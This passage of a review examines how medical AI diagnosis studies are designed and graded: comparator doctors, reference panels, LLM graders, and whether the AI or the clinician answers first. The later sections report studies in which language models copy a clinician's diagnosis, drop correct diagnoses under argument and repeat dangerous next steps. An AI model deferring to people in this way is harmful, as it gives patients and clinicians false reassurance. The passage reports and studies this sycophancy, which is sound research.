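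A pair also produces only one score, which hides differences between doctors that can be large. In a Microsoft study of very hard cases, physicians averaged 19.9%, but the best scored 41%. A team of two might include the best physician or two of the weakest, and testing the same team on more cases would measure its performance more precisely without showing which kind of team it was.

Pairs are unusual in practice as well. Barnett and colleagues describe diagnosis by a lone practitioner as the prevailing model. Hospitals do use ward rounds, case conferences and tumour boards (where specialists discuss cancer patients), so a consensus baseline suits a tool meant for those meetings. In most other settings, one clinician makes the decision, perhaps after a quick word with a colleague.

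Using pairs on both sides, as the HeartAgent study did, makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to pairs. A doctor who already has a colleague may have less to gain from the AI than a doctor working alone, because the colleague can also mention diagnoses that the doctor forgot.

The figures from Zöller and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much less. Individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the LLMs listed it in 31% to 51% of those. A physician who adopted every correct suggestion, and lost no correct diagnoses by doing so, could therefore gain 15 to 25 percentage points. Groups of five physicians missed the diagnosis in 22% of cases, and the LLMs listed it in 17% to 32% of those, so a group could gain at most 4 to 7 points. A pair would presumably fall in between. The gain for two doctors working together therefore probably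 understates what the same AI could offer one doctor.

A lone doctor could also benefit less from the AI than a pair does, because two doctors may be better at spotting a bad suggestion. The AI may also change how similar the doctors' errors are. *Tool and Trainer?* found that participants who had AI help during the task, but not during their training, scored 25.7 on a measure of shared errors, against 47.1 for those who never had AI, although reading the same advice might be expected to make people's mistakes more alike. Combining the answers of the AI-assisted participants also brought a larger gain. A study that tests only pairs can't separate these effects, so a hospital can't use it to predict what would happen if it gave the tool to doctors who work alone.

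### What comparison doctors may look up

The strength of a comparator also depends on the resources the physicians can use. Unlike the HeartAgent pair, the doctors in Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic agent, could not consult references.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors, who debate whether to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. One looks for evidence against the leading theory, and another objects to expensive tests of little value. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient, and a second program released further findings only on request.

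For the human baseline, the researchers recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Each worked alone, using a text chat to ask the same program for findings, with no limit on time or tests. On the 56 most recent cases, they were right 19.9% of the time and spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case. MAI-DxO reached 80% in one configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one. The headline that it was four times as accurate as doctors came from this comparison.

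The physicians were not allowed to use external resources. The instructions specifically ruled out search engines, language models and other online sources of medical information. Nori and colleagues give three reasons:

- The original cases are available online, so a search could have turned up the answer.
- Some search engines display AI-generated summaries, which might have given hints.
- The study was meant to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability, not the quality of the AI tools they might consult.

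The first two reasons are good ones for these cases. A control group with ordinary internet access may now get AI help whether or not the researchers intend it. But the ban also took away things doctors rely on every day. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that physicians can normally search, read guidelines, open a textbook, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The 19.9% therefore measures what generalists can do from memory on exceptionally hard cases.

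*Science* published the journal version on 22 October 2026, and its results show how much the ban on references mattered. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% on the complex cases without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. Access to references cut MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47, or from nearly four times the physicians' score to 2.3 times. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians, which fits the fairer comparison, in which physicians could use references. The gap was narrower on a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, where MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

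References close only part of the gap, and every physician still worked alone. MAI-DxO, by contrast, imitates a panel, and its most accurate version in the preprint ran several panels and combined their answers. Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with individual doctors or with hospital-style teams of generalists and specialists, and they consider it unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of these cases.

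Putting the same generalists into teams might not have helped much, though. A majority vote improves accuracy only when the voters are right more than half the time. If three doctors are each right in 20% of cases, with independent errors, at least two of them are right in only 10.4%. If their wrong answers never matched and they chose at random when all three disagreed, they would still reach only 23.2%. They could reach 48.8% if they always recognised the right diagnosis when one of them proposed it, but that takes someone who knows the disease. Microsoft did not test a team that included the relevant specialists, which would be a much stronger comparator.

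## Who decides which diagnosis is correct?

The comparison doctors' score depends on which diagnoses the researchers treat as correct, however good the doctors are. For the invented patient with tearing chest pain, a scan established the diagnosis. Many real patients never have such a decisive test, so researchers must take the reference diagnosis from another source, and every source has its own errors.

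### Four sources of a reference diagnosis

Tissue samples, genetic tests and months of follow-up usually give the most reliable answers. But doctors take biopsies from only some patients, so results from those patients may not hold for the rest. Researchers can use a weaker reference for everyone else, but it will produce more errors in that group. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 studies that relied on expert panels (*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*) and found that at least 8% used different references for different patients. A study might, for example, use autopsies for patients who died and a panel's opinion for those who lived.

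A published case report includes a diagnosis, usually well confirmed, that nobody can change after seeing the AI's answer. McDuff and colleagues and Nori and colleagues both used cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The drawbacks are that editors choose unusual cases and that a model's training data may include the diagnoses. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, guarded against the second problem by using 50 NEJM cases published after GPT-5's training data ended.

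The discharge diagnosis exists for almost every hospital patient and costs little to collect. It is also just the treating team's opinion, mistakes included.

The remaining option is a reference panel.

### A panel at work in Johannesburg

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, compared ten leading models with the ward doctors at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in South Africa. They collected 539 patient records with notes, laboratory results and scans. Panels of two senior specialists, either in internal medicine or in paediatrics, diagnosed 300 of these cases.

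The specialists read each case separately, then met and agreed on the main and secondary diagnoses, the differential diagnosis at admission, and the reasoning. After that, they looked at the ward's diagnosis and recorded whether they agreed with it. Last, they scored one AI answer from 1 to 5 on four scales. Because of this order, neither the ward's diagnosis nor the AI's answer could influence the reference.

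The panels disagreed with the ward in 137 of 300 cases (46%), according to the study's companion paper by Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* The researchers had picked 161 of the cases for strong disagreement between the ward and the models, so the 46% is not the hospital's error rate, but it does show how much the choice of reference can matter. On the other 139 cases, which were mostly a random sample, GPT-5.1 scored 3.43 out of 5 against the panels' diagnoses and the ward scored 2.63. About a quarter of that gap came from the differential diagnosis, which ward notes often didn't set out in a structured form.

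To see how well panels agreed, the researchers asked a second set of specialists to rescore 30 of the AI answers. The two panels gave exactly the same score only 30% to 37% of the time, depending on the scale. The correlation between their rankings was 0.40 for the diagnosis and 0.11 for the differential, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. These figures are rough because they come from only 30 answers, and the correlation for the diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67.

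The second panels received the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning but not the patient's record. The exercise therefore measured disagreement about marking. It doesn't show how often two panels would reach the same diagnosis from the same record.

### Incorporation bias and hindsight

Incorporation bias arises when the reference diagnosis is based partly on the output of the system being evaluated. If a panel reads an AI's list and chooses aortic dissection partly because the AI ranked it first, the AI's answer is counted as correct partly because it influenced the panel. The virtual primary care visits described earlier, in which the treating clinicians were the judges, are an extreme case.

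In 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the panel saw the result of the test under evaluation. This extra information may help the panel diagnose more accurately, but it can also bias the diagnosis. It is hard to predict whether the benefit outweighs the bias, so the reviewers recommend withholding the result.

This problem arose with the Johannesburg study's most striking result. Its two most senior panels rediagnosed the 20 cases on which the models and the first panels disagreed most. GPT-5.1 scored 3.29 against the senior panels' answers, while the first panels scored 2.57. Nine of the ten models outscored the first panels, according to the scores in the table, although a caption gives seven. Bassett and colleagues infer that many apparent AI failures may have been failures of the panels.

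They may be right, but the senior specialists had access to the models' and the first panels' diagnoses, and either could have swayed them. The result would be much stronger evidence if the specialists had written down their own diagnosis before opening the other two. Even then, 20 cases chosen for extreme disagreement would not give the panels' error rate on the other 280.

Hindsight can also affect how a panel judges a diagnosis. A panel that reads a complete record knows what the later scans showed and whether the treatment worked. This makes its own diagnosis more reliable, but it can make an early mistake look worse than it was. One remedy is to test everyone at fixed points in a patient's care. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* compared a model with physicians in a Boston emergency department at triage, at the first medical evaluation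 and at admission. Accuracy rose from one point to the next, so a diagnosis that looks poor at discharge may have been reasonable at triage.

In Johannesburg, the models and the panels worked from the same assembled record, whereas the ward doctors had made their diagnoses while busy and as information came in. Having a tidier record may explain some of the models' lead over the ward doctors. Hindsight could also have affected the differential diagnosis, since the panels had already read how the case turned out when they wrote down what a doctor might have suspected at admission.

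### When experts make the same mistake

A panel can avoid both problems and still be wrong. Suppose it gives the wrong diagnosis in 10 of 100 cases. An AI and a group of clinicians each diagnose 80 of the 100 patients correctly, but the clinicians were trained similarly to the panel and repeat its mistake in 8 of those 10 cases. The AI gets 8 of the 10 right and gives a different wrong diagnosis from the panel's in the other 2.

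| | Matches the panel when it is right (90 cases) | When the panel is wrong (10 cases) | True accuracy | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 78 | 2 correct, 8 repeat the panel's error | 80% | 78 + 8 = 86% |
| AI | 72 | 8 correct, 2 wrong in another way | 80% | 72 + 0 = 72% |

The clinicians and the AI are equally accurate, but the clinicians appear to lead by 14 points. The study gives the clinicians 8 points for wrong answers and denies them 2 for right ones, while it denies the AI 8 points for right answers. A perfect diagnostician would score 90% and look only slightly better than the clinicians.

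By the same arithmetic, AI assistance can appear harmful when it helps. If it leads the clinicians to correct 5 of the 8 errors they share with the panel, their true accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but their score against the panel falls from 86% to 81%. Shared errors can also bias the score in the AI's favour, if the panel and the model have learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbooks.

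### Scoring against several experts without a vote

A majority vote hides how divided the experts were. If seven doctors split four to three, the vote counts three of them as wrong. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) kept all seven opinions. Seven resident physicians read 360 medical conversations and gave three diagnoses for each, as did eight language models.

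The researchers counted how often a model's three diagnoses included a match with an expert's three, and averaged this over the seven experts. They then divided that average by the same average for pairs of experts to get a relative score. If a model matched the experts in 70% of conversations on average, and the experts matched each other in 60%, the relative score would be 70/60, or 1.17. A score above 1 means the model agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest score, 1.16, and Llama-405B scored 0.92.

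An "optimistic" version of the measure divides the model's best match with any expert by the worst match between two experts. This standard is easy to meet, because one expert whose diagnoses differ from the others' is enough to let a model pass. All eight models passed when judged on their first diagnosis, and six passed when judged on three.

Relative scores judge agreement more fairly when experts differ, because a model can score well without agreeing with doctors more than doctors agree with each other. They still don't measure accuracy, since a model that made the same mistakes as the seven residents would score very well. In half of the conversations, one doctor had played a patient with a scripted disease, so the correct diagnosis was known, but the relative scores use only the experts' opinions.

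### Same disease, different words

Once there is a reference diagnosis, a grader must decide whether an answer matches it. Exact matching would reject "heart attack" when the reference says "myocardial infarction", so most graders accept clinical equivalents, though it is difficult to decide what counts as equivalent. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), for example, uses an automated grader instructed to accept a diagnosis that is "identical or clinically equivalent".

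Under six rules written by Kopanichuk and colleagues, two diagnoses match if they are identical, differ only by a spelling error or are synonyms, or if one specifies the other, gives its stage or is a laboratory sign of it. A program trained on doctors' decisions applied the rules with 98% accuracy. This figure overstates how well the program performed, because only about one pair in ten was a true match, and a program that always answered "different" would have been right about 90% of the time. Of the pairs the trained program labelled as matches, 91% were true matches. The paper's examples of matches include pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the womb and fallopian tubes, with interstitial cystitis, a chronic bladder condition.

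Changing what counts as a correct diagnosis can affect a score more than most AI tools do. The medical reference service epocrates reports that one model, tested on 143 NEJM cases, put the right diagnosis first in 52% of cases and included it somewhere on its list in 78.3%. Its score was 97.9% when near misses also counted.

Buckley and colleagues found that generous scoring rules can also reward guessing. They gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of each NEJM case, although a full case has more than 1,000. GPT-5 still listed the right diagnosis in its top ten in 42% of cases, but in its top three in only 14%.

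*DDX-TRACE* (2026) uses a stricter scheme that labels each diagnosis exact, acceptable or unmatched. A diagnosis is acceptable only if it fits the case's marking guide or reference list; general plausibility is not enough. With separate labels, readers can see whether an AI's benefit comes from right answers or near misses.

### People and programs as graders

Graders should not know which answers came from doctors who used AI. Removing names may not be enough, because a long, polished answer can reveal that AI was used. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking everyone to answer in the same short format.

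Even blinded physicians disagree about scores, and they disagree more when grading reasoning than when grading diagnoses. In Buckley and colleagues' collection of graded answers, physicians gave the same score 92% of the time for NEJM diagnoses but 67% on a 19-point reasoning rubric. When a study reports a gain of a few points on such a rubric, readers need to know how much of that gain could come from a change of grader.

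Many studies, including PULSE, now use a language model as the grader. Models are fast and cheap, but their grades can differ from physicians'. On the 19-point rubric, physicians gave a set of answers an average of 74%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. Claude graded NEJM cases more strictly than the other two models but emergency cases more leniently than physicians did, so no single correction would fix its scores. Buckley and colleagues got better results by training a smaller model on physicians' grades for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on NEJM cases rose from 82% to 92%, which is as high as agreement between physicians.

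The Johannesburg study needed more than 10,000 scores, so it used a jury of three models: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The jury's scores averaged about one point lower than the panels' on the five-point scale. But its rankings of the answers were closer to the panels' than those of the second set of specialists were. For the diagnosis, the correlation between the jury and the panels was 0.68.

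The researchers corrected for the jury's strictness with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting conversion from jury scores to panel scores in which a higher jury score never converts to a lower panel score. They fitted it to 330 answers that the panels had scored. The ward's score rose from 2.50 to 3.57 and GPT-5.1's from 3.35 to 4.01. Calibration left the ward in last place but shrank the gap between the two from 0.85 points to 0.44, because raising every score towards the maximum of 5 reduced the differences between them.

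Rouillard and colleagues also counted diagnoses that the panels considered dangerous but another grader considered safe. The jury made this error in 4.2% of the dangerous cases and the second specialists in 16.7%. The second figure is uncertain because those specialists scored only 30 answers, and a single error among six dangerous cases would produce it.

Before trusting an automated grader, researchers should compare it with physicians who did not write the marking criteria, and compare those physicians with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) did this with 1,296 marking decisions. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The grader scored 0.861 against the physicians' majority vote, and individual physicians averaged 0.810 against their colleagues. *ClinConsensus* (2026)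 checks its graders against two independent groups of experts, which shows whether a grader's marks reflect medical knowledge or just one group's marking habits.

Researchers should also choose the grader by a rule they set in advance, as in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), so that they can't pick the one that favours their system. They should then test the grader on cases they did not use to tune it. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used 110 cases for physician ratings and calibration and kept 190 for the evaluation.

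A grader may also favour answers from its own model, a risk that *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes, though neither Buckley and colleagues nor Rouillard and colleagues found such a preference. In a study of AI-assisted doctors, it is more important to check that the grader is equally strict with both conditions. Taking half a point off every answer leaves the difference between conditions unchanged, but taking it off terse notes and not fluent paragraphs makes the AI appear to help even if the diagnoses are identical. The validation sample therefore needs answers from doctors with and without AI.

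The people who write the reference should not grade the answers either. Because they know what they meant, they may read their own view into a vague answer or mark down a sound answer that uses different reasoning. In Johannesburg, the panels that wrote the reference also scored the AI answers used to calibrate the jury. The second specialists, who had not written the reference, scored the reasoning 0.67 points lower on average, although they also lacked the patient's record. Rouillard and colleagues think systematic bias is unlikely because the panels followed set criteria. But one panel marked an answer as dangerous for omitting tuberculosis when tuberculosis was on the list.

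Annotators should not serve as test doctors either, a possibility that the HeartAgent paper leaves open.

### The case for panels

Despite these problems, researchers often have nothing better than a panel. No scan or blood test can show whether someone has migraine, and patients on a hospital ward have dozens of conditions that each need a different kind of proof. Bassett and colleagues chose panels for this reason. A panel can also weigh the whole record, including the patient's response to treatment, which no single test does.

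How much a reader can trust a panel depends on what the researchers record. In 27% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the experts discussed every case from the start, so only their final answer was recorded. In 11%, they voted separately and then discussed the cases they disagreed on. The method was unclear in 21%, and only 5% of studies recorded how certain the experts were.

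Independent first votes show where specialists disagree. Suppose two specialists' first votes match on 80 of 100 cases and they discuss the other 20. The researchers can then report results for the two groups separately. If all of the AI's benefit falls in the 20 disputed cases, that benefit depends on how the discussions went. Kellerhuis and colleagues warn against dropping the disputed cases, because doing so removes the patients who are hardest to diagnose and makes everyone look more accurate. The Johannesburg specialists reviewed each case alone first, but the two papers don't report how often they disagreed before they met.

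To estimate how often both specialists make the same mistake, researchers need some patients whose diagnosis was later confirmed by biopsy, surgery or autopsy, and a panel that diagnoses those patients without seeing the result.

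## Does it matter who goes first, and what does dialogue add?

Everett and colleagues randomised physicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, and the order made no clear difference to their overall scores. But when the AI had already read the physician's answer, it tended to repeat it, which makes its second opinion less useful. In later simulations, many other language models had the same tendency, and some nearly always dropped a correct diagnosis when a clinician argued for a wrong one.

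### Two workflows with the same AI

Everett and colleagues recruited 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine and 39 of them still in training. In December 2024 and January 2025, the physicians joined one-hour online sessions in groups of up to five and worked through as many as six vignettes. The vignettes and rubric came from Goh's trial. The graders did not know which group an answer came from, and they agreed closely with one another.

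The AI was GPT-4 with no extra training. It had long written instructions to analyse the case independently, listing five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, and then to compare its analysis with the physician's. The comparison showed where the two agreed and disagreed, and included a critique of each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case freely with the AI.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before answering. They could also ask for the comparison. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, PubMed and UpToDate. They then pasted in the case and their answer, read the AI's analysis and the comparison, and kept or revised their answer. The system failed to display the comparison in 10% of AI-second cases.

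| Condition | Who answered | Answers scored | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | The 43 AI-second physicians, before seeing the AI | 146 | 75% |
| AI-second | The same 43 physicians, after seeing the AI | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first | 27 other physicians | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | The custom GPT-4 | 30 | 87% |

The researchers randomised whole sessions rather than individual physicians, so the groups were probably less alike than they would have been with individual randomisation. One Boston hospital supplied 56% of the AI-first physicians and 35% of the AI-second physicians.

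### What the baseline and the AI-alone score measure

The trial had no separate control group. The 75% is the average score of the AI-second physicians' first answers, so the rise to 82% is a before-and-after difference in the same physicians and includes any effect of looking at a case a second time.

Comparing the AI-first group's 85% with the 75% that the AI-second group scored before seeing any AI output is better in one respect, because the researchers had randomly assigned physicians to the two groups. But the AI-second physicians knew they could revise their first answers, since the facilitator had demonstrated the workflow at the start, and their time was limited. They may have put less effort into those answers than a control group would put into its only answers. The estimated gain is also less precise, at 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15), compared with 6.8 points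 (4.0 to 9.6) for AI-second.

The article gives the AI's score when working alone as a mean of 87%, a median of 89.5%, and, in the abstract, 90%, which appears to be the median rounded up. The physicians' scores are means, so they should be compared with the AI's mean of 87%. That is 2 points higher than the AI-first group's score, rather than the 5 points implied by the abstract.

Even the 87% is approximate. It comes from 30 outputs, five per vignette, that the system produced for AI-first physicians. The rubric allows three next steps and the system gave seven, so the graders scored only the first three, although nobody had told the system to list its best suggestions first.

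Everett and colleagues attribute the physicians' gains to tailoring the AI for collaboration. They base this on the contrast with Goh's trial, in which access to ordinary GPT-4 made no clear difference. The unaided physicians scored about the same in both trials, and so did the AI alone, so the new design looks like the reason for the better result.

That inference is weak, because the trials differed in other ways. About 32% of the physicians in Goh's trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The two trials also used different graders. Goh and colleagues had a separate control group, so a second look could not inflate their result. To test the design, researchers would need to randomise physicians between the custom system and an ordinary chatbot.

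The conclusion became firmer between the preprint and the journal article. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), mentions only "potential gains" from tailoring. The published article credits the gains to tailoring, but it also describes the trial as exploratory and the effects as "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory", a caution missing from the preprint.

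### Did the order change the scores?

AI-first physicians scored 3.0 points higher than AI-second physicians (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). This result is compatible with a modest advantage from seeing the AI first, or with none.

The trial by Everett and colleagues was too small to find a modest difference between the two orders. They planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point gap, but the AI raised scores by only 7 to 10 points in total, so a gap that large would have required one order to produce nearly all of the benefit and the other almost none. They also based the sample size calculation on the number of cases, not the number of physicians. Answers from the same physician tend to be similar, so the trial may have been less sensitive than planned.

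The order seemed to matter more for what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and next steps. AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these, or about a third of a point out of four. The result is a reason to run a larger trial, but this was one of four secondary outcomes, and the p-value of 0.026 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing all four.

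Physicians in the AI-first group spent an average of 631 seconds on each case, compared with 688 seconds in the AI-second group, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. But all six were in the AI-second group, and excluding people from only one group weakens the protection against bias that randomisation gives.

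An earlier veterinary experiment also found that order had little effect on accuracy, but a clear effect on agreement with the AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise.

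The AI put a red triangle beside any finding that it rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% among those who answered first. The effect is easiest to see near the cut-off, where findings with almost the same AI rating either got a triangle or didn't:

| When the radiologist saw the AI's assessment | Reported when the AI's rating was 55–59% (no triangle) | Reported when the AI's rating was 60–65% (triangle) |
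|---|---|---|
| With the image | 20% | 48% |
| After answering | 25% | 40% |

Radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560, which was about 5% of those on which they and the AI initially disagreed. Their rise from 25% to 40% must therefore mostly reflect real differences between the findings. The rise was 13 points larger in the group that saw the triangles from the start, which is a rough measure of how much the triangles influenced them.

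This influence helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, participants who saw the AI's output from the start were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. The experiment had only 19 participants, so it could not have detected small differences in accuracy.

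Committing to an answer first may therefore protect people from bad advice but make them slower to accept good advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, found the same protective effect and discusses the risk that people become attached to their first answer. The AI-second physicians in Everett's trial were much more willing to revise their answers than the radiologists were. The physicians received a written argument instead of a triangle, and the procedure required them to decide whether to keep or change each answer.

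### An AI that has read the clinician's answer

The veterinary AI gave the same assessment whatever the radiologist thought, but a language model's output depends on everything in the conversation so far, including the clinician's own list. In the AI-second workflow, physicians pasted in the case and their answer together. The model's input therefore already included the physician's answer when it generated its "independent" analysis, even though it was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's input.

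Everett and colleagues noticed the problem in the transcripts and checked 58 of them, half from each group. In the AI-second transcripts, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time. To estimate how often this would happen by coincidence, the researchers compared the same physicians' lists with analyses the AI had written for the AI-first group, without seeing any physician's answer, and found complete overlap 3% of the time. For next steps, the corresponding figures were 52% and 24%.

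The check was unplanned, and its sample covered only two of the six vignettes. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed it up with 92 answers that 28 physicians had written in the trial. They ran GPT-4o, a model from the same family, 20 times on each case with the physician's answer and 20 times without. It listed at least three of the physician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs without the answer and 79.4% of runs with it.

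Copying matters most when the physician has missed the diagnosis, because a second opinion is most useful then. In 25 of the 92 answers, the physician left out both the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. The effect of reading one of these answers varied widely by vignette. For one vignette, GPT-4o listed the right diagnosis in 90% of runs when it read only the case, but in 2.2% when it also read the physician's answer. For another, the rate fell from 100% to 77.5%, and for three others it stayed at 100%.

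Lopez and colleagues then ran a larger simulation with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models at various settings, 21 versions in all, and gave each version every case in three forms:

- the case alone
- the case with an expert's reasoning, including a list of diagnoses that contained the right one
- the case with flawed reasoning, made by deleting the right diagnosis from the expert's list and replacing the expert's next steps with poor ones

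With the expert reasoning, the share of runs in which a model listed the right diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Much of that gain may be copying, since the right diagnosis was on the expert's list. The flawed reasoning lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the fall was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o did worst, dropping from 57% to 27%, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. The test was fairly gentle, because the flawed list omitted the right diagnosis but did not promote a wrong one.

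Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had rated each poor next step for the harm it could do. Of the steps that could lead to a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. GPT-4o repeated 30% of them in more than half of its runs, while ten of the 21 model versions repeated none that often.

A physician may not notice this kind of copying, because the AI presents the result as its own analysis. In Everett's trial, 97% of physicians in the AI-second group said seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of that increase probably came from seeing the AI repeat their own ideas.

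Changing the instructions can help. Lopez and colleagues added a note to the flawed reasoning saying that the clinician was unsure of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, then listed the right diagnosis in 73.0% of runs, up from 67.3%, and GPT-5 regained what it had lost. Expert reasoning still helped. For models that copy a lot, Lopez and colleagues also recommend that clinicians ask for the AI's opinion before entering their own.

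Asking the AI first keeps its opinion independent but lets it influence the clinician's. Software could keep both independent by generating the AI's opinion from the case alone, storing it, and revealing it only after the clinician has answered. The opinions could still influence each other when the system combined them, but researchers would have the original version of each.

### What did the dialogue add?

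Everett and colleagues invited every physician to discuss the case with the AI, but many didn't. In the AI-second group, 14 of 43 physicians (33%) never wrote anything beyond the required input, compared with 3 of 27 (11%) in the AI-first group. All 14 still changed their answers after reading the AI's analysis, so the written output was evidently enough to prompt revisions.

In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, out of four points, rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The article lists 83 as unchanged, which makes 147 cases, one more than the group completed. Eight cases rose from zero to four, and 11 of the 12 that got worse fell by only one point. The average gain was about 0.6 points. On the full rubric, physicians gained about 1.3 points out of 19, so a little under half of the improvement came from the final diagnosis and next steps. The rest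 came from the candidate diagnoses and the evidence for and against them.

These results don't show how much the conversation contributed, because the researchers did not randomise anyone to work without it. Physicians who chose to talk to the AI may have differed from those who didn't, for example by being more interested in AI or less sure of their answers.

Dialogue can correct a factual error. In one case, the AI described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold, and it corrected itself after the physician pointed this out. But a model that accepts every correction will also accept mistaken ones, so deferring to physicians is useful only if it depends on whether they are right.

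Lopez and colleagues tested this directly. After a model had listed its possible diagnoses, they asked it to choose one. If it chose wrongly, they presented a clinician's argument for the right diagnosis. If it chose correctly, they presented an argument for a wrong but plausible one. Each argument gave five reasons that fitted the case. The table shows how often six versions switched diagnoses, along with the effect of flawed reasoning in the earlier test.

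| Model | Fall in listing the right diagnosis after flawed reasoning | Switched to the right diagnosis when wrong | Switched to a wrong diagnosis when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 points | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.2 points | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 11.7 points | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 10.4 points | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.7 points | about 27% | about 6% |
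| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 3.9 points | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B accepted almost any argument. GPT-4o switched to the suggested wrong diagnosis in 78.5% of runs even when an experienced clinician would not have considered it. The versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3 that generate a long chain of reasoning before answering usually kept their diagnosis, even when it was wrong. GPT-5 without that reasoning was best at telling good arguments from bad ones, but it still dropped a correct diagnosis almost half the time.

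An AI that switches to the right diagnosis when a clinician argues for it adds little to the clinician's accuracy, because the clinician already has that diagnosis. The AI can improve the clinician's answer only when the clinician is wrong, and then it has to keep its own correct diagnosis when the clinician argues against it. For a clinician using GPT-4o in the way that Lopez and colleagues simulated, arguing would nearly always end the disagreement that could have exposed the mistake. A model that rarely changes its answer carries a different risk, because it may talk a clinician out of a correct diagnosis.

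Whether the clinician gave reasons also mattered, but the effect differed by model. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to a wrong diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for it and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often with reasons (42.9%) than without them (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine stated reasons more critically and treat a bare assertion as expert judgement, but their experiment did not test that explanation.

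These findings bear on the HeartAgent study, because HeartAgent ran on Llama-3.3-70B when the two cardiologists used it. Its several roles and its search for references may make it harder to sway than the model alone, but nobody has reported testing this. If they don't, the cardiologists may have been able to steer it to whatever they already believed, and any help it gave may have come mostly from its first reply, before they pushed back.

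No clinician took part in Lopez's simulations, and the arguments were short and polished. A medical student drafted the supporting reasons, and a physician reviewed them. Real physicians are often vaguer and may drop a point after one reply. The simulations therefore show how a model responds to a standard challenge, but not how often clinicians make such challenges or what they do with the response.

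The rates are much lower for easier questions. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how five open models responded to false claims in 1.2 million trials based on 500 general health questions. When the claim was part of the original question, the models endorsed it 2.5% of the time. When it challenged a correct answer, they switched to it 7.0% of the time. The rate ranged from 0.4% to 14.1% across models. The model with the lowest rate also graded all the answers, although its grades agreed well with human raters' grades.

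The models switched from a correct first answer more often when the challenger claimed to be a physician (9.0% of trials) than when the challenger was a layperson (5.1%). Citing a fake source made a false claim more effective in the original question but less effective in a follow-up, perhaps because the models then spent more of their reasoning checking it.

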